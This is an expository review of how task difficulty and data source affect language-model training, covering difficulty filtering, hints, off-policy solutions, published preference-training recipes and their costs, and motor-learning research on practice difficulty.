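According to the variance argument, a model should learn most from problems it solves about half the time. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The model attempted each problem 16 times, and the problem entered the training batch only if the success rate fell within a chosen range. Sampling continued until the batch held 16 problems. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests.

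| Success rates kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| Above 0% and below 100% | 27.3 |
| 10–90% | 28.4 |
| 20–80% | 29.8 |
| 30–70% | 30.1 |
| 40–60% | 29.9 |

(The five scores behind the second row actually average 28.1.) A 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.6 without filtering and 41.8 with the 30–70% band.

Runs that filtered out only easy problems or only hard ones scored between 23.8 and 25.9, below the unfiltered run. This is odd, because one of the filters removed only problems with no correct attempts, which should contribute almost nothing to training. Chance may be part of the reason, since one more correct answer on AIME raises that score by 3.3 points and the average by 0.7.

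With the 40–60% band, the model passed the unfiltered run's best validation score in less than half the training steps. But such a narrow band rejects many problems after the policy has already attempted them, and the extra sampling can make the whole run take longer. A somewhat wider band gave about the same final score with less wasted sampling.

Bae and colleagues also tried measuring difficulty only once, before training. With the 20–80% band, selecting problems by the starting model's success rate gave a score of 26.3, no better than not filtering. Selecting them by a larger model's success rate gave 28.4, and measuring difficulty throughout training gave 29.8. As the policy improved, it came to solve harder problems half the time, so a selection made at the start went out of date.

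### HS-STaR: boundary problems and preference pairs

*HS-STAR* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to DPO. It defines a boundary problem as one where the policy's success rate is between 12.5% and 87.5%. In a pilot experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, the researchers measured each problem's difficulty with 100 attempts. DPO on boundary problems alone scored 0.2 points higher than DPO on all problems, while DPO on only the easier or only the harder problems did much worse.

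Sampling a hundred attempts per problem takes too much compute for ordinary use, so the HS-STaR method starts with three. It labels a problem easy if all three answers are right and a reward model rates the reasoning highly, and hard if all three are wrong and the reasoning scores poorly. Everything else counts as a boundary problem. The total number of attempts is set to average eight per problem, and the method uses the remaining attempts on the boundary problems. It then pairs correct answers with incorrect ones and trains with DPO. The table compares ways of allocating the remaining attempts, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The scores are averages over seven mathematics tests after three rounds.

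| Where the remaining attempts went | Average score |
|---|---|
| All problems equally | 45.7 |
| Easy problems | 44.2 |
| Hard problems | 42.2 |
| Boundary and hard problems | 46.0 |
| Boundary and easy problems | 47.2 |
| Boundary problems | 47.5 |

Across four models, HS-STaR beat the best alternative by 0.8 to 2.2 points. A version trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.2 on six tests, and a public model trained from the same base with GRPO averaged 48.4. DPO on the policy's own answers can therefore come close to online reinforcement learning on this kind of problem.

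Boundary problems may help mainly because they supply more pairs. HS-STaR matches each correct answer with a wrong one until either kind runs out, so eight attempts at a problem yield 2.9 pairs on average at a success rate of 50%, but only 0.4 at 5%. Xiong and colleagues fixed the number of attempts but not the number of pairs, so their comparison can't show whether a model learns more from a boundary-problem pair than from a hard-problem pair.

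### When very hard problems still helped

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. They ranked problems by the starting model's success rate and trained with GRPO on a tenth of them. On GSM8K, Qwen3-14B gained 39.4 points from the hardest tenth, 34.9 from a random tenth, 24.3 from problems of median difficulty and 8.3 from the easiest tenth.

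However, the hardest tenth of a school mathematics set is not very hard for a 14-billion-parameter model. Groups of attempts had mixed results in 29.5% of training steps with the hardest problems and 7.8% with the easiest, so the hardest problems were most often in the useful range, and the finding agrees with the filtering experiments. The frequency of mixed groups doesn't fully explain the gains, because it was about the same for random and median problems (18.4% and 18.9%), yet the model gained ten points more from the random ones.

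The gains are also suspiciously large. Qwen3-14B must have started at 60.6% or lower to gain 39.4 points. But Beliaev (2026) measured 88.2% on the same test for an untrained Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters in *Max Out GRPO Signal*. Some of the improvement may have come from learning the expected answer format.

Qu and colleagues applied a stricter standard of difficulty, using problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary GRPO on these problems still raised the model's success rate on them from 0.6% to 13.6%. The starting rate was not zero, and a few early successes were enough to start the learning.

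Adding 1,000 easier problems to the mix left the success rate on the hard ones at only 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, in which on-policy training keeps improving the policy on problems where it already earns rewards while progress on other problems stalls. But the easier problems raised the AIME 2025 score from 49.6% to 61.9%, so the better mixture depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

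### How a partial solution adjusts difficulty

A developer can also make a hard problem easier by supplying guidance. The usual method has five steps:

1. Obtain a correct solution from a person, another model or a rare success of the policy itself.
2. Put the opening of the solution in the prompt as a hint.
3. Let the policy finish the solution several times, and check the answers.
4. Update the policy on the tokens it wrote, leaving out the tokens of the hint.
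5. Shorten the hint as the success rate rises, until the policy works without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy finds the right opening once in 1,000 attempts and finishes correctly from there half the time. Eight unaided attempts have a 0.4% chance of including at least one success. Supplying the opening raises that chance to 99.6%. The hint is off-policy, but the policy trains only on its own continuations, so training never has to raise the probability of text that the policy would hardly ever write.

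This works only if the policy later reaches similar points without help, because practice at finishing solutions could leave it no better at starting them.

### Constant hints

In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for such transfer with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained to reason at length. They selected 1,000 problems on which the model had failed all 512 attempts, then kept sampling until it produced one correct solution to each. They then trained on each problem four times, once without a hint and three times with the first 40–80% of the solution as a hint.

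The hints stayed the same throughout training, but performance without them improved. On the original training problems, accuracy was 45 percentage points higher than with the best alternative, supervised fine-tuning on the same solutions followed by reinforcement learning. The two methods used equal computation, including the computation needed to find the solutions. Hints taken from a Qwen model's solutions worked about as well as hints from the Llama model's own solutions.

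In a separate test, Setlur and colleagues trained only on problems with hints. Accuracy rose first on problems with hints about as long as those used in training, then on problems with shorter hints, and finally on problems without hints. This progression took many more training steps when all the training hints were very long.

Qu and colleagues used shorter hints, usually the shortest opening of a human-written solution that let the policy succeed once. Each hard problem appeared both with and without its hint. The table shows success rates in per cent, measured without hints. The hard problems were the training problems, and AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions.

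| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, no hints | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| GRPO, with hints | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| GRPO, no hints, 1,000 easier problems added | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| GRPO, with hints, 1,000 easier problems added | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |
| Supervised, full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
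| Supervised, hint plus the model's own ending | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |

Hints helped most on the hard problems when training also included easier ones. Training the model to imitate the human solutions that the hints came from worked far worse than using those solutions as hints, and it lowered both competition scores below the starting model's.

Another experiment suggests why the skill transferred. When Qu and colleagues told the policy to continue from the hint without repeating or reworking any of it, the policy solved more problems with hints but did worse without them. They think a policy that goes back over the hint practises from points it could plausibly reach alone. For the same reason, they argue that models which reason at length and revise their work don't need fading hints.

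### Fading hints

Beliaev's results support fading hints if the fading follows the learner's progress. His method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, aims for a success rate of 50%. Every ten training steps, it measures the recent success rate across problems, then shortens the hints if the rate is too high and lengthens them if it is too low. Harder problems get somewhat longer hints. Over the last fifth of training, the maximum hint length shrinks to zero.

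He trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 6,800 hard mathematics problems, giving each method the same computation. The table shows success rates without hints.

| Training | Held-out hard problems | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 57.8 | 6.5 |
| GRPO, no hints | 30.1 | 63.7 | 10.1 |
| Constant hints | 36.2 | 65.4 | 13.7 |
| Hints fading on a fixed schedule | 36.8 | 67.4 | 13.5 |
| Hints adjusted to the success rate | 48.2 | 70.1 | 17.2 |

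Fading hints on a schedule was hardly better than constant hints on the held-out problems, while adjusting the hints added more than 11 points. In further runs, constant hints withdrawn at the end of training gave only 38.7, whereas adjusted hints without the final withdrawal gave 44.8. Adjusting hints usually shortens them over time, because an improving policy needs shorter hints to stay at 50%.

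The exact target mattered less. Targets between 37.5% and 62.5% gave scores of 46.5 to 48.2, differences that could be due to chance. A target of 12.5% gave 41.9 and one of 87.5% gave 43.8, both still well above the score with constant hints. The gain over GRPO without hints was larger for smaller models, at 22.2 points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 9.2 points for one with 4 billion.

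These numbers need confirmation. Beliaev is an independent researcher who has not released his training code, and he ran most of the variations only once. The constant-hint method in the table is his own adaptation of Setlur and colleagues' method. In product recommendation, *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) favours choosing each hint's length once, before training, and suggests that recomputing it can make the policy adapt too much to unstable hard examples.

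A longer hint doesn't always make a problem easier. Beliaev found that lengthening the hint lowered the success rate in about 6% of his measurements. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), which added solution steps one group at a time, the model alternated between success and failure on 68–75% of problems as the hint grew. Extra steps sometimes distracted the model, and a few pivotal steps mattered more than the hint's total length. In *ADHint* (2025), hints covering 20% of a solution worked best, keeping average rewards between 0.5 and 0.7, and longer hints gave worse results.

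A hint can also be advice about the problem. In *Teach to Learn* (2026), hints written by the current policy led to a score of 50.2, compared with 48.8 for fixed hints from a larger, 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Only the policy's hints changed during training, so the higher score could come from updating the hints or from which model wrote them.

### Mixing in another model's full solutions

LUFFY, a method from Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, trains on outside solutions directly. Each group contains seven attempts by the policy and one correct solution by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. If k of the policy's seven attempts succeed, the group's average reward is (k + 1)/8, so the outside solution has an advantage of

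$$1 - \frac{k+1}{8} = \frac{7-k}{8}.$$

This is 0.875 when the policy fails every time and zero when it always succeeds. The push towards imitation therefore fades as the policy improves, without a schedule.

The outside solution contains tokens that the policy finds unlikely. The usual off-policy correction would weight each token by the policy's probability for it divided by R1's. LUFFY sets R1's probability to 1, because it is usually unavailable. A token with probability p then has a weight of p, so the policy learns least from the tokens it most needs to learn. LUFFY replaces this weight with

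$$\frac{0.1\,p}{(p+0.1)^2}.$$

The weight of a token with a probability of 0.01 rises from 0.01 to 0.083, while that of a token with a probability of 0.5 falls from 0.5 to 0.139. The more likely token then counts 1.7 times as much as the less likely one, down from 50 times.

WPO does the opposite of LUFFY and gives unlikely responses less weight. The two are compatible because WPO's benefit came from weighting rejected responses, whereas LUFFY's outside solutions are all correct and training only raises their probability.

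The table shows average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics tests and on three tests of general and scientific knowledge.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Supervised, R1's solutions | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

LUFFY improved performance in mathematics without the loss in other subjects that came with supervised fine-tuning. Without the new weights, performance under mixed training rose quickly but ended at the same level as on-policy training. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on hard problems, its rewards fell to zero with on-policy training but rose steadily with LUFFY.

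Qu and colleagues could not get the method to train stably on human-written solutions to their hard problems, and Setlur and colleagues got better results from hints. R1's solutions are long chains of reasoning, much like the text these models learn to produce, whereas human solutions tend to be terse. Reweighting may help only if the outside solution resembles the policy's style.

### From checked answers to preference judgments

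A checker gives two correct proofs the same reward, but a judge may prefer the clearer one. So when every attempt in a group is right or every attempt is wrong, the group provides no training signal in GRPO but can still yield a preference pair, though perhaps one with a narrow gap. This weakens the case for discarding very easy and very hard prompts when a judge compares responses. Essays and advice also have no success rate until someone decides what counts as success. HS-STaR trains on preference pairs, but a checker decides which answer in each pair is correct.

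Hints are harder to carry over to preference learning. A response the policy wrote with a hint is on-policy for the prompt that included the hint, but it may be very unlikely for the original prompt. Using it as the chosen response to the original prompt would bring back the likelihood distance that hints avoid. Supervised training on such responses did poorly in Qu and colleagues' experiments (last row of the table), with a success rate of 5.1% on the hard problems, compared with 13.6% for GRPO without hints. DPO might behave differently because it also uses a rejected response and a reference policy. InCo-DPO, which borrows the first few tokens of a stronger model's response, shows that very short openings can work in preference learning. However, its openings do not fade, and the studies of longer and fading hints all used rewards instead of preference pairs.

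## What published training recipes do

Developers who train a model for release choose its prompts, responses, judge, loss and learning rate together, then publish the final combination. Such a recipe is observational evidence that a certain kind of data can work at scale, but the same model might have done as well with data from another source. Ablations, in which the developers change one part of the recipe and train again, are better evidence of cause, though few vary only the data's distance from the model's current competence.

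### Where the responses come from

Six open projects cover most of the range. Meta released Llama 3 in 2024. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, produced the models in *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025). *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes small models from the French company Mistral, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) covers two models from the Swiss AI Initiative. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to answer questions by searching the web over many steps.

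| Model | Chosen response | Rejected response | New responses | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Recent versions of the model, sometimes edited by people | Recent versions of the model | Each of six rounds | People |
| Tülu 3 | Many models, including Tülu | Many models, including Tülu | None after the start | GPT-4o |
| Olmo 3 Think | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | None after the start | None: the larger model always wins |
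| Ministral 3 | Current policy | Current policy | Throughout training | Reward model |
| OffSeeker | Its own starting policy | Its own starting policy | None after the start | Language model |
| Apertus 1.5, 8B | Current policy, best of 12 | Current policy, worst of 12 | Every batch | Qwen3.6-27B |
| Apertus 1.5, 70B | Best from 24 models, later its own best of 8 | Worst from 24 models, later its own worst of 8 | None at first, later every batch | Qwen3-235B, later Qwen3.6-27B |

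For Llama 3, Meta deployed several recent versions of the model in each round and showed annotators two responses from different versions. The annotators marked which was better and by how much, and could edit the better one to improve it. Meta ran DPO mainly on the newest batches, to keep the data close to what the current policy would write, and left out pairs that the annotators considered similar.

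Tülu 3 used fewer of the model's own responses. For prompts the model had already seen in fine-tuning, *Tulu 3* lists 19,444 on-policy instances and 96,911 off-policy ones, so about one in six was on-policy. An experiment by He and colleagues suggests that how developers combine the sources matters as well as the proportions. With half the responses from the model and half from outside, results were good when either kind could be chosen or rejected, but much worse when every chosen response came from the model and every rejected one from outside, or the reverse.

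In the recipes from 2025 and 2026, the models learn first from stronger models and finish on their own responses. Ministral 3 imitates a larger Mistral model before its preference training, and OffSeeker imitates proprietary models. Olmo 3 follows its outside pairs with reinforcement learning on its own attempts. The same order worked best for Zephyr in Sun and colleagues' experiment. But the recipes are not independent evidence for this order, because developers borrow from each other. The Apertus team took its prompts from an Olmo 3 dataset and cited the delta learning hypothesis to support its rule for choosing pairs.

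### Olmo 3's tests of the gap

Olmo 3 adopted preference pairs with a large model's response as chosen and a small model's as rejected, after imitation of the large model had stopped helping. Further fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter development model on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered its average over ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO with the same responses as chosen and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected raised it to 72.9.

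Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on these tests and Qwen3 0.6B averaged 35.1, so one source was well above the learner and the other well below it. *Olmo 3* suggests that imitation failed because the chosen responses were weaker than the data the model had already trained on. They were not weak compared with the model's own performance.

The developers compared several sources of preference pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long chain of reasoning. The table shows average scores over nine tests.

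| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous model, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| New responses from better models, judged by GPT-4.1 | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models added | 56.3 |
| The same, always rejecting the worst response | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs together | 60.4 |

Replacing the old response models with better ones brought no improvement until the developers made the rejected responses worse. They think the newer models were all so good that their responses hardly differed. Combining the judged pairs with the Qwen3 pairs added another 2.8 points, but about two thirds of that came from one test, BIG-Bench Hard.

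These ablations vary the gap within pairs and the labelling method. None replaces the outside responses with Olmo's own, so they do not test whether off-policy data was the better choice.

A later test suggests that the recipe may not suit every learner. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), the same pairing of Qwen3 32B and 0.6B raised Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct's average score by only 0.17 points, while a preference dataset designed for a small OLMo 2 model raised it by 3.18. The explanation given in the paper's subtitle is "single-pair generator biases", meaning habits peculiar to the two models that write all the responses.

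The order of training stages gives some indirect evidence about combining off-policy and on-policy data. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model had an average score of 70.1. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to 71.9, DPO alone to 72.7, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. Training on off-policy pairs therefore helped even when on-policy training followed, although each figure comes from a single run.

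### Apertus 1.5's comparison of offline and online DPO

Among these recipes, Apertus 1.5 gives the most direct comparison between training on other models' responses and training on the model's own. Its developers trained the 8-billion-parameter model in several ways from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and tested how well it followed instructions. In the table, offline DPO uses a fixed set of responses from 24 other models, and online DPO uses new responses from the model being trained.

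| Training after fine-tuning | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

*Apertus 1.5* attributes the gain to on-policy training, but the comparison does not isolate that effect. The offline recipe also differs from the online one in using a larger judge that scores four qualities, a loss that corrects for length, and a lower learning rate. The two tests also cover only instruction following.

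Online DPO alone did not work for the 70-billion-parameter model, whose responses became short and brittle. The developers therefore trained it first on the outside pairs and then on its own responses, which improved it in every area. The outside pairs may have helped by supplying longer answers from the other 24 models. After reinforcement learning, the 70-billion-parameter model's answers averaged only 253 tokens, and if nearly all its samples were short, picking the best of eight could teach it little about writing longer ones. After both stages of DPO, its answers averaged 495 tokens and its AlpacaEval score had risen from 25.9 to 59.4.

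The opposite problem, responses that never end, was one reason Ministral 3's developers used on-policy data. They sampled two responses from the current policy and automatically rejected any that fell into an endless loop. A fixed dataset from other models would rarely contain that fault. *Ministral 3* states that online DPO clearly improved on both fine-tuning and offline DPO, but gives no figures for the comparison. Adding online DPO after reinforcement learning improved the 8- and 14-billion-parameter reasoning models on chat benchmarks, but the 3-billion-parameter model showed no significant gain on public tests.

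### Choosing refusals for safety training

Safety training raises the same choice on a smaller scale. For requests that the model should refuse, *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares chosen responses written by people with ones the model wrote under a system prompt telling it to refuse. The developers adopted the model's own refusals. These are likely to match its style but, like responses written with a hint, may be very improbable without the instruction.

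Failed recipes are rarely published, so the published ones probably make every approach look more reliable than it is. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) is an exception. It reports three failed attempts to make a one-billion-parameter Portuguese model safer with DPO, on off-policy pairs, on pairs generated by the model itself, and later on a public dataset. In the on-policy attempt, the model learned to rank the training pairs almost perfectly, but its answers did not change, even on the training prompts.

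They attribute this to a strong tendency to comply and a small dataset. DPO can change the relative probability of two complete responses without changing which first token is most likely, and the first token often determines whether an answer becomes a refusal. Changing the source of the pairs does not remove that problem.

### What fresh responses cost

On-policy data require a lot of computation because the developer has to keep generating responses during training. In its online stage, the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model generated 12 responses to each of 242,688 prompts, about 2.9 million in all. The 70-billion-parameter model generated only eight per prompt to limit computation, but its online stage still needed 144 computing nodes, with 128 for training and sampling and 16 for the judge. Its offline stage used 16 nodes for training. That figure excludes generating responses with 24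 other models, but the developers could do that once, in advance, and share the results.

Long responses make sampling even slower. In a typical reinforcement-learning run for Olmo 3, each step took about 1,000 seconds, and training accounted for only 125 of them. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the developers assigned 20 nodes to sampling and 8 to training, and the training nodes still spent 75% of their time waiting for responses.

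One of their remedies makes the data slightly off-policy. They update the sampling model's weights while it is generating a response, so different parts of the response can come from different versions of the policy. In a benchmark, this raised the sampling speed from 1,358 to 2,949 tokens per second. They found no loss of accuracy.

Labeling responses adds to the cost. GPT-4o's judgments for Tülu 3 cost roughly four cents per prompt, and a developer who samples new responses in every round has to pay for new judgments each time. The Apertus team scored 6.2 million outside responses on four qualities, with a separate request for each quality, for a total of about 25 million judgments.

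During online training, slow judgments also delay the next update, so the team switched to a judge about a ninth of the size and scored only helpfulness. The four scores had been so closely correlated (0.84 to 0.92) that dropping three probably lost little. Olmo 3's large-over-small pairs need no judge.

### When each response is a long search

An agent may run many searches and read many web pages to produce a single response. Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent with GRPO for 50 steps, which cost about $350 in search fees. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes, so the run lasted roughly a day. Using a price of $1 per 1,000 searches, they estimate that the main training runs of two other agents cost more than $2,900 and $4,300 in search fees. At that price, their own run would have used about 350,000 searches. Large bursts of searches can also exceed a provider's limits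 or fail, which makes training less stable.

OffSeeker, a search agent, was trained only on searches recorded beforehand. It first imitated 33,000 successful searches by proprietary models. It then attempted each task several times, and a language model scored the attempts. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. The agent wrote both responses in every pair, so the data, though offline, were still on-policy when DPO began.

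DPO improved the agent on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. On GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and multi-step reasoning, its score rose from 47.6 to 51.5. WebExplorer-8B, a similar-sized agent trained with online reinforcement learning, did better on three benchmarks and worse on the other three. The two agents also differ in their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling once.

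Zhou and colleagues list OffSeeker's search cost as zero, but that figure covers only training. Collecting the imitation data and the agent's own attempts required searches. The saving comes from collecting each attempt once and reusing it.

### Open datasets and undisclosed ones

Many developers avoid these costs by using a public preference dataset. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five such datasets by training the same models with the same settings. The table shows average scores on 14 tests for two models that started from supervised fine-tuning on Tülu 3's data.

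| Preference dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Tülu 3 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |

Tülu 3's dataset was best for both Llama and Qwen. Its on-policy part came from a model built on Llama, so all the responses were off-policy for Qwen. Qwen still gained 3.0 points, compared with 3.9 for Llama. The datasets also differ in size, subject and labelling, so their ranking is weak evidence about how far the data should sit from the learner's current competence.

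Labelling is a weakness in four of the five public preference datasets, where an independent reward model agreed with the recorded preference only 70–80% of the time. Djuhera and colleagues used reward-model scores and prompt ratings to select pairs from all five. The resulting mixture was 30% smaller than Tülu 3's dataset, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. A developer who replaces a public dataset with freshly sampled and judged responses therefore often changes the label quality as well as the distance between the data and the learner.

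The leading closed laboratories publish little that could settle this question. Djuhera and colleagues note that most frontier models are released without their preference pairs. The open recipes may also be a poor guide to what those laboratories do, because most open developers can use responses from a stronger model. A laboratory training the strongest model available can't do this and must rely on its own models, people, or weaker models.

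## Motor-learning experiments on task difficulty

Researchers who study movement distinguish *performance*, how well someone does during practice, from *learning*, what the person can still do later. They make this distinction because people keep changing after they stop practising, forgetting some of what they could do and consolidating the rest, partly during sleep. A language model's parameters, by contrast, stop changing when training ends, which is usually when developers test it.

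Researchers measure learning with a *retention test*, which repeats the practised task after a delay, often at least a day so that participants have slept. A *transfer test* also changes the task, for example by having participants throw from a new distance.

### When practice results mislead

The best-known difference between performance and learning comes from the order of practice. Suppose a tennis player is learning three serves. In *blocked* practice, she finishes all her attempts at one serve before starting the next. In *random* practice, she mixes the three serves. Switching between serves makes practice harder, and researchers call this source of difficulty *contextual interference*.

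Battig described the contextual interference effect in verbal learning in 1966, and Shea and Morgan first tested it with movements in 1979. Their participants learned to knock down small barriers in three prescribed orders. As Czyż, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) recount in *High contextual interference improves retention in motor learning*, the blocked group, which practiced one order at a time, was faster during practice but slowest when it later took a retention test in random order.

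Learners tend to misjudge their own progress in the same way. *An extended challenge-based framework for practice design in sports coaching* (Hodges and Lohse, 2021) describes experiments in which people who practised in blocks expected to retain more than people who practised in random order. A coach who chooses between schedules based on practice results, or on players' opinions of which one is working, can therefore pick the worse one.

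### The challenge point framework

Harder practice does not always lead to better learning. To explain when it should, *Challenge Point* (Guadagnoli and Lee, 2004) relates the difficulty of a task to the learner's skill. *Nominal difficulty* depends only on the task, whereas *functional difficulty* also depends on the learner and the conditions of practice. A three-metre putt has the same nominal difficulty for everyone, but its functional difficulty is high for a beginner and low for a professional.

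*Nominal and functional task difficulty in skill acquisition* (Sanli and Lee, 2015) varied both kinds of difficulty and used two transfer tests. Participants made a rapid finger movement towards a target. The target's distance set the nominal difficulty, and the order of the distances during practice set the functional difficulty. Two schedules can therefore contain the same targets but differ in how hard they are for the learner.

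In this framework, practice is a source of information. Someone who knows exactly what will happen on the next attempt learns nothing from making it. Harder tasks have less predictable results, so they make more information available, but a learner can interpret only a limited amount. A beginner whose golf ball flies off in a different direction each time gets plenty of information but can use very little of it.

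This gives two curves plotted against functional difficulty. Performance during practice falls as difficulty rises, slowly at first and then steeply. Learning starts near zero, rises to a peak and falls again. The peak, called the *optimal challenge point*, lies where performance has begun to drop but has not collapsed. As learners improve, the same task surprises them less, and the peak moves towards harder tasks.

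Hodges and Lohse caution that frequent errors can lower motivation, and that a discouraged learner may stop practising sooner. They add that a difficulty is useful mainly if it resembles the conditions in which the person will use the skill. For example, practising at high speed helps if competition limits the time to respond.

The framework is hard to refute because its curves have no numbers on them, whereas the 85 per cent rule predicts a particular accuracy. If harder practice improves retention, a supporter can conclude that the easier practice was below the optimum, and if it reduces retention, that the harder practice was above it. To test the framework convincingly, researchers have to estimate the optimum in advance, or compare at least three levels of difficulty and find that people learn most from an intermediate one.

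### Few direct tests, with mixed results

Tests of Guadagnoli and Lee's framework are rare. In *Challenge Accepted*, Thomas, Paul and colleagues (2025) found 2,479 publications up to February 2024 that cited Guadagnoli and Lee's paper, but 1,473 of them did not discuss or use the framework. After further screening, 100 publications remained in which the framework played a substantial part. Of these, 54 were original studies, about 2% of the 2,479.

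The number of tests is actually lower than 54, because the review also included studies that only used the framework to design their training. In one of these, researchers interviewed seven trainee doctors and six of their teachers about a simulator for an ultrasound-guided procedure. All the trainees found the simulator useful, but that is no evidence that its level of difficulty was better than another.

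Wadden, Hodges and colleagues (2018) came closer to a test in *Individualized Challenge Point Practice as a Method to Aid Motor Sequence Learning*. In their first study, participants responded as fast as they could to signals that followed repeating sequences. Those who improved more slowly during practice responded faster in the retention test. The researchers then used people's starting performance and rate of improvement to design individual schedules with low, moderate or high contextual interference. In the second study, with 14 young adults, the high-interference schedule led to the fastest responses in the retention test.

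The hardest schedule did best, so the experiment did not reach the point where extra difficulty starts to do harm. The result fits the framework, but it fits the simpler claim that more mixing is better equally well. All three schedules were individualized, so comparing them can't show whether fitting practice to the person helped.

In *Optimizing challenge through performance-contingent practice in dart-throwing*, 20 novices made 210 throws in blocks of three. Half moved closer to the board or further away depending on their success. Each of the others was paired with someone in the first group who had a similar starting score, and threw from the same distances as that partner regardless of their own success. Both groups improved, and their accuracy did not differ.

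This is weak evidence against adjusting difficulty to the learner. With ten people per group, an experiment has only about a 40% chance of detecting even a large difference of 0.8 standard deviations. The partners also had similar starting skill, so the distances copied from the first group probably suited the second group fairly well. Participants who were more accurate at retention had practised from further away and rated their practice as more challenging, but better throwers would move further from the board whether or not doing so helped them learn.

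Some of the other experiments that Thomas and colleagues summarize count against the framework. Bootsma and colleagues had 36 young adults practise a task at low, medium or high difficulty. Difficulty affected their speed and errors during practice but not how much they learned or transferred. The amount of learning was related to initial skill in the medium and high difficulty groups, but not in the low difficulty group. This does fit the idea that skill and difficulty interact.

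In a 2021 experiment by Hodges and colleagues, participants used a cursor to reach for targets. One group's schedule dropped each target once the learner hit it with consistently low error, so that group practised the difficult targets most and the easy ones least. It then did worse than the other groups in the retention test. It may therefore be worth continuing to practise easy material even after learners stop making many errors on it.

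The most consistent support comes from three studies by Beik and colleagues in older adults. An algorithm set the practice schedule for a movement-timing task based on the task's nominal difficulty and the learner's performance so far. People who practised this way made fewer errors than the comparison groups in all three studies.

Researchers have also tried to measure functional difficulty independently of its effect on learning, which would make the framework easier to test. Akizuki and Ohashi had people practise balancing at four levels of stability. In the least stable group, they found substantial changes in salivary amylase, an enzyme they used as a sign of the body's response to challenge. These changes agreed closely with participants' ratings of their workload.

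### Starting easy and raising the difficulty

If the best difficulty rises with skill, a learner should do better by starting with an easy version of the task. Ludolph, Giese and Ilg (2017) tested this in *Interacting Learning Processes during Skill Acquisition*. Thirty people spent 90 minutes learning to balance a pole on a moving cart in a computer simulation. A trial counted as a success if they kept the pole up for 30 seconds.

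The pole falls faster when the simulated gravity is stronger. One group started with gravity at 1.0 m/s², which rose by 0.1 after every success until it reached 3.5, so the group needed 25 successes to reach full difficulty. The other group practised at 3.5 from the beginning.

The median time to a first success was 2.8 minutes in the gradual group and 24.2 minutes in the other group. In the last five minutes, when gravity was the same for everyone, the gradual group kept the pole up for longer, although it had spent less time at full difficulty. Each increase in gravity briefly made people react later and balance for less time, until they adjusted.

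Ludolph and colleagues argue that early success gave people more chances to repeat and refine what worked. In both groups, people who succeeded more often at the beginning also did better at the end. Talent could explain that correlation, since a naturally good balancer would do well throughout. The difference between the groups is better evidence, but it was measured at the end of a single practice session, so it reflects performance rather than lasting learning. In the Shea and Morgan experiment, the group that did better in practice did worse later.

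The experiment also didn't separate the effect of raising gravity gradually from the effect of raising it in response to each person's successes. That would have required a third group with a fixed schedule of increases.

### Mixed and blocked practice across many studies

Contextual interference has a much larger literature than the framework. Two 2024 reviews by overlapping teams covered it, one on retention (Czyż and colleagues) and one on transfer (Czyż, Wójcik and Solarská, *The effect of contextual interference on transfer in motor learning*). Both compared random with blocked practice and pooled results only from delayed tests.

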